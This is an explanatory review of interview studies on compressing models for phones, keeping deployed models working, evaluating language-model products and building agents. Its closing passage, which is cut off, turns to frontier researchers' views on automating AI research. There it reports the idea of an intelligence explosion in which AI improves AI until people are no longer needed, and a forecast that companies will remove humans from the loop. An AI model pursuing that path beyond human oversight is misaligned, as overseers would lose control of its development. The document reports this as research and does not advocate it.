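Developers usually store a model's weights, the numbers inside it, in 32 or 16 bits each. Quantisation means storing them in fewer. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, and four bits only 16. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, a 4-bit version rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values, 0.133 apart, so 0.30 becomes 0.333. Quantising the activations too, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next, often speeds up the arithmetic. A related technique, palettisation, replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of shared values. This makes the model smaller but not faster, because the device has to look the values up.

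Pruning removes the weights that matter least. Removing individual weights can make a model 10 to 100 times smaller, but most chips are slow at processing a matrix with many scattered zeros, so the smaller model may take almost as long to run as the original. Removing whole blocks of the network avoids this slowdown, but a team can remove much less this way before accuracy suffers.

In distillation, developers train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large, accurate one. They can then quantise the small model.

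### A smaller design before any compression

The experts advised considering the whole project before choosing a compression technique, whereas newcomers tend to start with the latest one in the research literature. To illustrate the order in which the experts work, suppose a team wants the phone's camera to name plants.

The team first trains a model of any size to find out whether the task is possible. It succeeds with a model of 25 million 32-bit weights, which takes 100 MB. It then looks for a smaller design that is accurate enough, and finds one with 5 million weights, which takes 20 MB. Next it estimates how much compression could save and agrees on a budget with the people in charge of the product, say 4 MB of storage and 10 milliseconds per image. The team compresses the model only after setting this budget. If the compressed model cannot meet a strict budget, the feature does not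 ship.

Apple's teams set budgets for size, speed, battery use and heat based on how people will use the feature. A model that processes live video may have only a few milliseconds per frame, and one that listens all day for a spoken command must use very little power. Budgets are larger for features that the user starts on purpose and for models that can wait until the phone is charging overnight. Heat constrains every team because a hot phone slows itself down. Several models may be running at once, so teams cannot work out memory use in advance and have to load all the models onto a device and measure it.

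The participants put designing a smaller model ahead of compressing a large one because they found the savings from design more reliable. A compression technique that works on one model may save nothing on another, sometimes after weeks of engineering. One expert called compression "more like a last resort" that "can shave off 20-40%" of an oversized model, and said that a smaller design would save far more. A design with fewer weights usually also needs fewer multiplications, but storing the same weights in fewer bits may not reduce them.

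The expert's range looks low, because going from 32 bits to 8 alone removes 75% of the storage. The study does not record what the expert was measuring or from what starting point. Perhaps the models were already at 16 bits, and the team left their most sensitive parts alone. *How Weight Encoding Affects Language Model Placement and Performance* (2026) gives an example of how the saving shrinks in that case. A small model of 27.9 million weights took 55.9 MB at 16 bits and 30.1 MB at 8 bits. The saving was 46% rather than 50% because 2.1 million weights stayed at 16 bits.

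Published measurements of a small model's efficiency hold only for the hardware the researchers used, and a phone's chips may not support the operations that a new design relies on. Participants therefore advised testing on every device the team plans to support, including old ones.

### How much retraining to pay for

Once the design is settled, participants choose a compression method largely by how much training it requires. The method that requires the least is post-training quantisation, which converts the weights of a finished model to lower precision. One expert said a team can usually go down to 8 bits this way without losing accuracy. Ten of the 30 participants discussed using it.

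If accuracy falls too far, a team can fine-tune the compressed model, training it a little more to recover accuracy. Pruned models almost always need this. Six participants described doing it successfully.

The most resource-intensive method builds compression into training. *QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for quantisation. At each step, the software rounds a copy of the weights, measures the model's error with that copy, and uses the result to adjust the unrounded originals. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so an exact calculation would show that no adjustment makes any difference. The software therefore calculates the adjustments as if rounding changed nothing. The model gradually learns weights that still work well after rounding. Eleven participants had used quantisation learned this way and considered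 it the best method for demanding features such as live video. They said it has to be planned from the start, "from day 0, not day 100" as one expert put it.

Hohman and colleagues identify the participants behind each head count by code, which shows that the counts overlap. The list for post-training quantisation names one toolmaker twice, so it covers nine people, all of whom also spoke of fine-tuning or training with compression. The three lists together cover 16 people: ten of the 13 compression experts, four of the six toolmakers, and only two of the 11 who built models for products.

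The other 14 may still have used compression. Three of them, all product builders, said it sometimes works extremely well and sometimes fails totally, which they presumably knew from trying it. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how often product teams use each method, though they fairly reflect what the experts discussed.

### Measuring the savings before training

Training can take days, so a team would like to know beforehand whether the easier method will be enough. Two participants recommended building the planned network with random weights, quantising it, and running it on the phone. Its answers are useless, but its size and speed depend little on the values of the weights. Size depends on the number of weights and how many bits each takes, and speed depends mostly on the operations the network performs.

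The plant team could try this with its design of 5 million weights.

| Bits per weight | Size | Within the 4 MB budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20 MB | No |
| 16 | 10 MB | No |
| 8 | 5 MB | No |
| 4 | 2.5 MB | Yes |

If the 8-bit version takes 7 milliseconds per image on the phone, the team knows after an afternoon's work that it can meet the speed limit but will miss the size limit by 1 MB. It can remove a fifth of the weights and keep the rest at 8 bits, or keep 3 million weights at 8 bits and store the other 2 million at 4 bits. Either option brings the model to 4 MB. It can also store everything at 4 bits and, if it follows the experts' advice, build the quantisation into training. Each choice affects the training run, so the team needs to decide before starting it.

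The table assumes that every weight shrinks, which seldom happens. The small language model described above takes 10.7 MB when each quantised weight can have only three values (stored in 2 bits). The 2.1 million weights left at 16 bits take up 4.2 MB, about 40% of the total, though they are under 8% of the weights. An engineer would notice this after loading the real file onto a phone, but might miss it when calculating the size on paper.

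The trick cannot predict accuracy. It also works badly for networks that stop early once they are confident of an answer, because their speed depends on what they have learned.

### Boxes that jittered

Several participants told the interviewers the same story about a model that detected objects in live video and drew a box around each one. During development, the team noticed that the boxes in its demonstration were jittering, although the metrics for the latest version had not changed. Someone eventually realised that the team had quantised the entire network, including the final layer, which produces the positions of the boxes.

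An invented example shows how a metric can miss a fault that is easy to see. Suppose a model's final layer outputs the left edge of a box around a dog in a video frame 1,920 pixels wide, and 8 bits give it 256 possible positions, about 7.5 pixels apart. If the dog's true edge is almost halfway between two positions, the slightest movement makes the drawn edge jump 7.5 pixels, perhaps many times a second. Yet rounding never moves the edge by more than 3.8 pixels, and a box 400 pixels wide that is 3.8 pixels out of place still has a 98% overlap with the correct one. Because the fault is in the differences between frames, a test that scores each frame separately would show almost nothing wrong.

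Another participant had seen the same thing and advised against quantising any output that is "fine grain". Hohman's team turned this into a rule that the final layer should stay uncompressed when the model's output has to be continuous or smooth, or when users watch it change many times a second. The rule is based on one well-attested incident and one similar recollection, but a mechanism also explains it, which makes it more convincing than most advice from so few cases.

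Errors can also build up inside a network without anyone noticing. One expert described a network that adds the outputs of two branches and stores the sum in few bits. If one branch produces numbers between −100 and 100 and the other between −1 and 1, an 8-bit sum has to cover −101 to 101 in steps of about 0.8. The second branch's whole range then spans fewer than three steps, so most of its information is lost. Participants advised checking that the ranges in the compressed model still match those in the original.

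A compressed model may also keep its average accuracy while getting worse for a group that is rare in the data. One expert's team therefore checked which mistakes a compressed model made, as well as how many. Counathe's team cites later research that supports this advice, showing that quantised language models can differ from the originals in behaviour and bias. Other teams built demonstration apps that let colleagues switch between the original and the compressed model on a phone, because a model could pass every test and still feel worse to use.

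### Four bits after training

One expert was unusually definite about quantisation to 4 bits or below. "It's almost impossible to use post-training quantization", the expert said, because accuracy falls too far, so a team must build the compression into training. Later results suggest that this advice was wrong for the large language models that came afterwards, and the published record does not quite support it for small vision models either.

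*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) compares several post-training methods on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million weights. At full precision, the model classified 76.13% of test images correctly. Two methods from 2020 and 2021 kept its accuracy at 75.84% and 75.88% with 4-bit weights, and above 75% with 3-bit weights. So researchers had already done on a benchmark what the expert considered almost impossible.

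The expert may still have been right about Apple's products. The comparison covered only weights, whereas product teams often quantise activations too. Apple's teams had usually made their models smaller before compressing them, and a smaller model probably has less redundancy than ResNet-50. Many of their models also estimated positions or other continuous quantities, and participants found these much harder to compress than classifiers. All of the better methods need more than simple rounding, so teams without good software for them might never have seen these results on their own models.

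Work on language models tested the claim at a much larger scale. Frantar's team published GPTQ in October 2022, three months after the last Apple interview. The method could quantise a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor, without retraining. Earlier researchers had done little more than round the weights of models that size.

GPTQ rounds a network's weights one layer at a time. It runs 128 passages of web text through the model to collect typical inputs to each layer. It then rounds the layer's weights a few at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each step so that the layer's output changes as little as possible.

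In a made-up example, a layer multiplies two inputs by weights of 2.4 and 3.4 and adds the results, but it can store only whole-number weights. When both inputs are 1, the output should be 5.8. Simple rounding gives weights of 2 and 3, and an output of 5. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 2, which is 0.4 too low, and adds ρ × 0.4 to the second before rounding it. Here ρ measures how closely the two inputs move together in the sample text, assuming they are of similar size. If they always move together (ρ = 1), the second weight becomes 3.8 and rounds to 4, so the output is 6, much closer to 5.8. If they are unrelated (ρ = 0), the second weight stays at 3.4, and GPTQ gives the same result as simple rounding.

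Frantar's team measured the damage in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a real text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. The table gives results for OPT, a family of language models of different sizes.

| Weights in the model | 16 bits | 4 bits, simple rounding | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, GPTQ |
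|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.65 | 37.28 | 31.12 | 53.85 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.63 | 48.17 | 15.47 | 20.97 |
| 2.7 billion | 12.47 | 16.92 | 12.87 | 16.88 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 11.32 | 10.31 | 11.61 |
| 175 billion | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 8.68 |

The expert's rule holds fairly well for simple rounding. Rounding to 4 bits made the largest model worse than an uncompressed one a thirteenth its size, and rounding to 3 bits raised the perplexity of all five models above 1,000. With GPTQ, the largest model's perplexity rose almost not at all at 4 bits and about 4% at 3 bits. GPTQ worked much less well on small models. The perplexity of the one with 2.7 billion weights, about the size that phones now run, rose 3% at 4 bits and 35% at 3 bits.

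The same figures show that the advice to shrink the design first depends on how good the available compression is. A developer with limited memory could pick an uncompressed model with 1.3 billion weights, which takes 2.6 GB and has a perplexity of 14.63, or one with 2.7 billion weights compressed to 4 bits with GPTQ. The compressed model takes roughly 1.5 GB and has a perplexity of 12.87, so it is both smaller and better. With simple rounding, its perplexity would have been 16.92, and the smaller design would have been the right choice. Shrinking the design first still makes sense when speed or heat is the problem, because the bigger model does about twice as many multiplications for every word.

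### Phones and servers since 2025

The expert would have found Apple's later models only partly familiar. Apple (2025) reports that its phone model stores its roughly 3 billion weights at 2 bits each, except for the table that turns words into numbers, which uses 4 bits per weight. The 2-bit weights were learned through quantisation-aware training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that the model is uniformly 2-bit, which agrees with Apple's report, but describes the method as palettisation. Apple's own account is better evidence of the method.

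Apple compressed its much larger server model after training, packing each block of 36 weights into 128 bits, or 3.56 bits per weight. It used a format designed for compressing surface images in computer graphics, which Apple's graphics chips already have circuits to unpack with almost no overhead. The engineers also stored a 16-bit number for each block, which brought the total to 4 bits per weight. They then trained a small set of extra weights to recover the lost quality, which took far less training than the phone model needed.

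According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Meta released two quantised versions of its smallest Llama 3.2 models, which it designed for phones and similar devices. One was trained with quantisation and the other was quantised after training. The post-training method first applies a mathematical rotation to the weights to remove extreme values that reduce accuracy at low precision. The same review puts the limit for flagship phones in 2026 at about 4 billion weights with 4 bits each.

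Researchers in 2026 disagree about how far post-training methods can go. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) call methods based on GPTQ the de facto standard and improve on them in *G²PTQ*. GPTQ treats each layer separately. Many later versions consider the whole model but estimate the effect of rounding only once, at the start, so the estimate goes out of date. *G²PTQ* updates the estimate before each block of layers, and quantised a model with 8 billion weights in 2.24 hours.

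Counathe and colleagues find that post-training quantisation is increasingly brittle because newer models reason through long texts, where small errors accumulate. They write that below 4 bits it degrades sharply unless the device does extra decoding work, which slows the model down. They note that Google has released a quantisation-trained version of one of its small Gemma 4 models, and report that their own training method does even better at 4 bits.

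Each team is promoting its own kind of method, so neither is neutral, but they disagree less than they seem to. It is now widely accepted that a team can quantise a large model's weights to 4 bits after training and keep most of its quality. They disagree about how much quality the model loses on long tasks. At 2 bits on a phone, the evidence still favours training the model for low precision. The expert's limit is now lower, and it depends more on the model's size than on whether it handles images or text.

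### Advice that aged and advice that was always narrow

The rule about the final layer still holds, but it applies less widely than it seems to. The reasons the Apple specialists gave for it concern video and other smooth outputs. A language model chooses its next word from a fixed list, so a slight shift in one option's score doesn't cause a visible tremble, as it can with a box drawn on video. Developers still treat the ends of a network with care. Frantar's team kept the output layer at 16 bits, and Apple gave its word table more bits than the rest, but their reasons may differ from the ones the specialists gave.

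The warning to begin on day 0 is now dated. Counathe's team took a Gemma 4 model that Google had already trained and produced a 4-bit version with about 600 million tokens of further training (tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models read). Apple trained its phone model on about 14 trillion tokens before compressing it. The models are different, but a gap of more than 20,000 to one suggests that a team can add the compression late without repeating the whole training run. Compressing to 2 bits takes more training, and Apple's engineers repeated every stage with fewer steps in each.

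The expert's figure of 20% to 40% is also out of date, since going from 16 bits to 2 cuts storage by more than 85%. The preference for redesigning first has held up better at Apple. In 2025 the company reduced the working memory its phone model needs for a conversation by letting later layers reuse results from earlier ones. It also found that distilling from a larger model during the last tenth of training made pruning whole blocks unnecessary.

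In 2026, Apple announced an AI model for phones that has 20 billion weights, which would take 5 GB even at 2 bits each. The phone keeps the weights in storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion into working memory at a time, depending on the request. It chooses which weights to load when it reads the prompt, because storage is too slow to swap them for every word. In 2022, one expert complained that people treated the resources available to a model as fixed, although what a phone can spare changes from moment to moment. Apple's new design varies what the model uses, but based on the task, not on how busy the phone is.

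Researchers have gone further. *Millie 2* (2026) describes a model with 177 billion weights that phones can run by streaming it from storage. One version uses 1.66 bits per weight, and another uses 2.54, which comes to about 56 GB. In 2022, Frantar's team needed 63 GB for a model of almost the same size at 3 bits per weight, and celebrated fitting it on a single server processor. A 56 GB file is probably larger than any size budget the Apple participants worked with, so the result is better evidence of what phones can do than of what a company would ship.

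Hohman's team said it expected some of the practices it recorded not to last. It had less reason to expect that companies would publish the kind of advice it had collected in interviews, but Apple's 2025 report includes several such details about training at 2 bits. Training was more stable with AdamW than with Adafactor, both common procedures for updating the weights, and lower learning rates helped. Four values spaced evenly around zero (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, before scaling) gave smoother training than a lopsided set. The report gives reasons for some of these choices but doesn't say how many unstable runs it took to find them.

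## Keeping deployed models working, and judging products built on language models

Apple's specialists do most of their work before a model ships, while other practitioners look after models already in use, where the incoming data keeps changing and users notice mistakes. During the 2021–2022 academic year, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley interviewed 18 machine learning engineers, who put models into live use, which they call "production," and keep them working. The researchers reported the interviews in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) and, with a rearranged analysis, in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024).

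The 18 engineers worked on products such as self-driving cars, advertising, banking and chatbots. Six each worked at small, medium and large companies, and all had at least five years' experience. The researchers first recruited from their own professional contacts, who were mostly in the western United States, and then advertised in online communities to correct the imbalance, but 12 of the 18 still worked in that region. The researchers wanted ideas for new software tools and interviewed only engineers, so product managers and others who depend on the models appear only through the engineers' descriptions.

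### Four stages and a lot of supervision

The engineers described a loop of four stages that people supervise throughout: preparing data, experimenting, releasing changes in steps, and monitoring the result. The researchers had expected software to run most of the work once a model was finished.

Automatic jobs collect and clean new data on a schedule, and often retrain the model on it in the same run. Getting the right answers to train on is difficult. Retraining a spam filter every night requires knowing which of yesterday's messages were spam, but users may not report them for days, or at all. One engineer in finance waited at least two weeks to learn how good a model's predictions had been. To shorten such waits, another company paid freelancers to label about 20 examples every day.

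Next, the engineers try to improve the model. Many were working on a model somebody else had built, and one company's models had been running for six or seven years. Nine of the 18 recommended giving the model new information before redesigning it. They kept each change small, often editing only a settings file, because small changes are easier to check and to merge with colleagues' work.

A promising change then goes through several tests, each closer to real use than the last. The spam filter team would first try the new version on stored messages. It might then run the new version in shadow mode, where both models sort live mail but users see only the old model's decisions. Next, the team would give the new version to a small share of users, then a larger share, then everyone. At each step an engineer reviews the results and decides whether to go on, often based on a business measure such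 as the number of people who subscribe. Shadow mode doesn't work for recommendation products, because users can't click on recommendations they never see.

This process can take more than three months. A manager in advertising estimated that 40% to 50% of ideas reached a first launch and that the company then dropped about half of those, leaving 20% to 25%. Shankar and colleagues therefore think the common complaint in industry articles that 90% of models never reach production is misguided. If engineers try many versions and keep the best, most versions should fail. This is a fair reply for companies that already run a model, but it doesn't address companies that never manage to release one, and the team recruited only people responsible for models in live use.

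Six of the 18 interviewees described a rota in which one engineer at a time is responsible for the model after release, usually for a week or two. Automatic checks watch the incoming data for missing or impossible values. One engineer recalled the kind of problem they flag: "This data is supposed to have 50 states, there's only 40". Many of the alarms are false. If a model's data has 200 columns and the check on each column gives a false alarm on 1% of days, at least one false alarm goes off on 87% of days (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), assuming the checks are independent.

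Engineers learn to ignore most alerts. One who worked on recommendations said that 90% of them needed no immediate action, and called this the figure "on record". New engineers at the advertising company panicked on their first on-call shifts, so they accompanied a colleague until they knew the patterns, which nobody could write down as a rule. An engineer in cloud computing said that the monitoring software was easy enough to build, but no one knew what thresholds to set. When someone had set them by hand and then left the company, the remaining engineers struggled to interpret them.

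### Repairs that need no diagnosis

The engineers favour quick experiments because they can rarely predict which idea will work. The manager of a self-driving car team considered a "scary high experimentation velocity" the most important thing, and said that the most productive colleague was the one who ran the most experiments. But another manager criticised "keeping GPUs warm", the urge to keep every processor busy, because it discourages people from thinking about which experiment is worth running. A third participant got more done after switching from testing five ideas at once to concentrating on one a week.

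Speed affects how engineers explain their results. According to the self-driving car manager, people try everything and then "backfit some nice-sounding explanation for why it works". Three other participants described something similar, and one admitted having to invent reasons when customers demanded them. If researchers do the same, the reasoning at the start of a technical paper may have been worked out after the result it appears to predict. But only four participants described this, and they were talking about product work.

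Five participants kept an older or simpler model ready in case the current one failed. Finding the cause of a fault can take a long time, and in the meantime a mediocre model is better than none. One engineer's company had switched to a backup model even though it was less profitable.

Engineers also make quick repairs by writing rules by hand. A model that picked out names in text kept misidentifying the Egyptian president, whose name has many spellings. Correcting the model would have meant relabelling the training data, so the engineer added a rule that recognised similar spellings. A customer-support chatbot tended to invent opening hours, so its team blocked any suggested reply that mentioned a time. These rules accumulate, and one engineer said that removing them was too risky even after the model improved, because nobody could be sure what else depended on them.

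Frequent retraining protects a model against slow changes in the data, such as new slang in spam, so several participants didn't worry about them. One team retrained daily so that its model was never more than a day out of date. Others retrained hourly or every few months, and nobody reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. One participant described the choice as "finger to the wind", and another simply started the next training run when the last one finished. Retraining faster than anyone can check the data is risky, because a corrupted batch then goes straight into the model.

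Fallback models, rules and retraining all let an engineer restore a service without finding out what went wrong. This is practical, but it often leaves no explanation to publish, which is why so little of this knowledge appears in papers. The interview accounts are fairly credible, since few people would falsely admit to ignoring alarms.

### The same interviews under different headings

In 2022, Shankar and colleagues named three things that decide whether a deployed model succeeds: velocity, validation and versioning. Velocity means trying ideas quickly, and versioning means keeping track of old models, data and rules. Validation means testing changes, dropping bad ideas and looking for faults as early as possible. In 2024, without holding further interviews, they replaced validation with visibility, which means that everyone affected by a model, including colleagues who are not engineers,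 can see what the whole system is doing.

The 2022 version already contained evidence for the new theme of visibility. Both versions quote the self-driving car manager's advice to make every part of the system easy to inspect. The 2022 version uses the quote to discuss how hard faults are to find, and the 2024 version also uses it to support visibility. The researchers did not change their minds about testing, which the 2024 version still describes at length. They published that version in a journal series on cooperative work and gave more space to teamwork, so the new label may reflect a different readership as much as a different reading of the transcripts.

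Both sets of themes can be right, and the choice of three came more from the researchers than from the engineers. In 2024 the team grouped its detailed labels under five headings, such as tasks, operations and bugs, none of which is one of the three Vs. The researchers added the Vs afterwards as a summary, drawing partly on other people's studies. Someone who cites visibility as what the 18 engineers considered important is therefore citing a summary that could have been different, even if everyone had agreed on how to label the transcripts. The practices are better supported, because the fallback models, the invented opening hours and the daily retraining appear in both versions.

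The wording of the quotations also changed between versions. In 2022, the cloud computing engineer said that the early stages of a release don't give "a good sample" of how the model will behave. In 2024, the same engineer doesn't have "a good idea" of this until production, and in the title engineers have "no idea". If these all come from one remark, its wording grew stronger each time. The team kept only redacted automatic transcripts, so nobody can check the wording against a recording. The mildest version fits the engineers' practice best, because a staged release would be pointless if they learned nothing before the end.

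### Judging a product when another company trained the model

Many product teams can no longer retrain their model, because they use a large language model that another company runs and shape its answers through the prompt. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who build such products, including tools for medical note-taking, legal research and creative writing. Only seven were software engineers or data scientists. The rest were researchers, designers and marketing staff, so some of the differences from the Berkeley interviews may come from the participants' jobs rather than the technology.

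The researchers grouped what participants did to evaluate their products into ten activities.

| Activity | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Consulting experts, such as lawyers or doctors | 15 |
| Turning vague aims, such as "engaging", into something they could check | 14 |
| Choosing metrics that they could explain or act on | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
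| Agreeing with colleagues on what to measure | 13 |
| Trying the product informally and judging by feel | 12 |
| Trying to turn one-off tests into reusable ones | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
| Writing down methods for others to use | 6 |

Practitioners call the informal trial a "vibe check", and few could explain what they did in one. The designer of the writing assistant came closest, describing how they gave the same kind of prompt to a series of fictional characters, asked of each reply "does that feel right?", and entered marks in a large spreadsheet. The procedure was systematic, but the marks still depended on the designer's intuition. Another participant went back over outputs that had felt wrong, worked out why, and turned the reasons into written criteria. This is one of the few accounts in these studies of how someone put their know-how into writing.

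Few participants were satisfied with automated tests. Some teams tried older formulas that score a text by comparing it with a reference answer, and three used one language model to judge the output of another. Nobody ran the large public benchmark suites on a product, and one participant called them "bordering on useless".

### Scores that do not show what to fix

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had results they couldn't turn into improvements, which is the gap that the study's title refers to. Some of these results were impressions. For example, one young Black woman found a training chatbot patronising, which its makers had not noticed. They took her complaint seriously, but the cause could have been the prompt's tone, the chatbot's assigned personality or the length of its replies.

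In other cases the result was a precise number with too many possible causes. A company chatbot typically searches a collection of documents, passes what it finds to the language model, and asks for an answer based on it. If it answers 54 of 100 test questions correctly, the score doesn't show why the other 46 failed. Reading what the search found for each failure might show that the right document was missing in 30 of them, and rewording the prompt would do little for those. This check requires a person with time and a list of which document holds each answer. Without such a check, a team can only watch the number. One participant repeatedly asked colleagues what they would do if the score for "groundedness", or how far answers rest on the documents, came out at 0.5. They promised to watch for trends, but nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

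Van der Maden and colleagues present this gap as previously undocumented. They contrast it with earlier machine learning, where an alert led to a known response such as retraining. The Berkeley interviews only half support the contrast. Two of those engineers had already complained that monitoring services gave them statistics they couldn't interpret or act on, and one of them tracked such figures mainly to have an explanation ready when performance fell. But the engineers could fix a model by retraining it, even without knowing what was wrong. Teams that rent a model can't retrain it, so an unexplained score is a bigger problem for them.

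The researchers also argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and will remain so even with better metrics. They cite a study at Microsoft in which teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, so small or inexperienced companies are not the only ones that rely on human judgement. But to show that vibe checks are necessary and not just common, someone would have to give teams better automated tests and see whether they still needed the checks.

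Their practical advice is to plan the evaluation before building the product, record what the team learns from each observation, and change only one thing at a time. Measuring the effect of a single change takes more test cases than many teams have. If a chatbot gets 80% of 50 questions right, the standard error is nearly 6 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057), so a rise to 84% after a small change to the prompt could easily be luck.

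In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) describe how teams write prompts, based on hour-long interviews in Korean with five practitioners. One spent two months only adjusting prompts, then settled for the accuracy reached. On another team, three developers spent an hour or two asking the product about 100 questions, and finalized the prompt if the answers looked good. Such a session finds common faults but can miss rare ones. A chatbot that fails on 3% of questions has about a 1 in 20 chance of answering 100 without a failure, and at 10,000 questions a day it would give about 300 bad answers. The developers' questions may also differ from those of real users. Some teams did count errors properly, but one participant said they could arrange human review of the answers only about once a month.

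Teams now use prompts for some of what hand-written rules used to do. One of the five had considered a separate filter for unwanted requests, found that it would slow the product down, and put the rules in the prompt instead. The chatbot team in the Berkeley study blocked every reply that mentioned a time, and that rule always worked the same way. A language model may not follow an instruction, and a new line in the prompt can also change unrelated answers, so teams have to test again after each fix. They still collect failures and test against them later, as the Berkeley engineers did. One company in that study had three people review the failed predictions every week, whereas the test cases that Lee and Kahng heard about were often just a list in a shared document.

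Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the researchers held them to help design a tool. Unlike most such teams, they then built the tool and compared it with a simpler one in a laboratory study of 16 people. Participants using the new tool wrote more detailed prompts and built larger test sets. This is close to the kind of test that Deng and colleagues asked for, although it was not done inside a company.

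### Choosing a model from a public ranking

Public leaderboards rank language models by their scores on fixed tests or by votes from people who compare two answers. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer science researchers how they use these rankings to choose a model. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo and by snowball sampling. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew. One said, "90% of my usage is based on recommendation". They also tried models on their own tasks, and often stayed with one that was good enough.

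The study's figures don't support the paradox in its title, that all eight participants distrusted the rankings and used them anyway. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards, and one of these had never checked a ranking. By the researchers' count, only three used rankings to narrow their choice. The interviewers showed participants examples of leaderboards, so some were giving opinions on something they had only just seen. The same applies to the finding that all eight preferred rankings based on votes. The study is reasonable evidence of what people want from a leaderboard (seven asked for prices), but not of how they use one.

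Language researchers and some product builders seem to treat a high leaderboard rank as a reason to try a model. The three researchers who work on language were all familiar with leaderboards and said that reviewers expect them to compare their methods with the top-ranked models. Some of the product builders interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues used leaderboards to draw up a shortlist, then did their own testing.

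### People who build agents

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a company database. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in live use or on trial, and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described such a system. The research ran from April to November 2025. In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. In most cases, builders used a ready-made model without further training. They kept their agents simple because simple ones behaved more consistently.

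Teams building agents still released them in stages, but the first users were often their own employees, because mistakes there did less harm and someone was on hand to catch them. The Berkeley engineers kept an old model in reserve in case the new one broke. Some agent builders keep old models for a different reason. Their prompts and tests suit the old model's behavior, and part of the product stops working on the new one, so they have to run both side by side.

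The figures describe the agents that companies had managed to release and were willing to discuss. Every survey question was optional, so many percentages are based on 50 to 70 answers. The ten-step limit is probably the most outdated finding, since the teams were using models such as OpenAI's o3, which newer ones have since replaced. Pan and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as fixed rates.

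In the newest study, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents that write and repair software. The interviews took place between February and May 2026, and 15 of the participants worked at large technology companies. Most participants used such agents to build their own. As writing code became easier, their effort moved to deciding what the agent should do, reviewing its code and testing its behaviour. They increasingly wrote the tests first and used the results to guide the work. They also stored and tested successive versions of their prompts as they did their code, which extends the Berkeley engineers' habit of versioning.

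Two of the problems they described are worse forms of older ones. The Berkeley engineers had parts of their systems that nobody dared to touch because the person who understood them had left. Agents now add code faster than developers can read it, so there may never have been anyone who understood it. Engineers at Google had long warned of the other problem, that changing anything in a machine learning system changes everything. Lyu and colleagues call the new version "change nothing, change everything", when the company that supplies the model updates it and the agent plans its work or uses its tools differently although its builders have altered nothing. Engineers who owned their model could return to the previous one, but customers can do so only if the supplier keeps it available.

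In a follow-up survey of 80 builders, between 71% and 95% agreed with each of the five changes in working practice that the researchers identified. This is weaker support than it looks, because respondents were rating prewritten statements and the survey had no comparison group like the one that cast doubt on many of the claims Wan's team collected.

The researchers had 52 findings and chose 11 to discuss in detail, partly because these went furthest beyond earlier work. That is a sensible way to write a paper, but practices that have hardly changed since 2022 were the least likely to be chosen, so the job may look newer than it is.

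## What researchers at frontier AI companies say about AI doing their work

Most of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed used agents to build their own agents. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, want to go further and have models do the research that produces their successors. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about automating this research and development (R&D). The team described an intelligence explosion to participants as a process in which AI develops better AI, which develops still better AI even faster, until people are no longer needed.

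The Berkeley engineers described models that had broken and what they did next, while Field's participants mostly described things that had not happened yet. An interviewee can report daily work very accurately and still forecast poorly, so the two kinds of answer need to be weighed separately.

### Who agreed to talk

The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. When the interviews took place in August and September 2025, seven worked at a frontier AI company, which the team defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Four more had worked at one before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

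The team recruited 25 participants. It found seven by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and writing to people who had built tools for AI-assisted research or argued about the scenario. It found eight through workshops at two leading machine learning conferences, on topics such as models that improve themselves without supervision. The last ten came from snowball sampling and from contacts at the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers and also paid for the study.

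The team sensibly asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, to avoid hearing from a single circle. But the first two recruitment routes favoured people who had already published on the subject, so researchers who thought it too fanciful for a paper were unlikely to be invited. The sample is better for collecting arguments than for measuring opinion in the field, and Field and colleagues say they make no claim about consensus.

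Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Participants could skip questions, change their answers within 48 hours, and review their quotations before publication. The study describes speakers only in general terms, such as a research scientist at a frontier company. Some people with confidentiality agreements probably agreed to talk because of these conditions. The conditions also let participants withdraw awkward remarks, and the study does not record whether anyone did.

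### From assistant to developer

Seventeen participants expected roughly the same progression, in which AI tools first speed up programming, then handle parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally carry out whole cycles of research. One company researcher thought that a model very good at coding would already have most of the abilities needed for machine learning research. A professor expected companies to remove people from the process once people were slowing it down.

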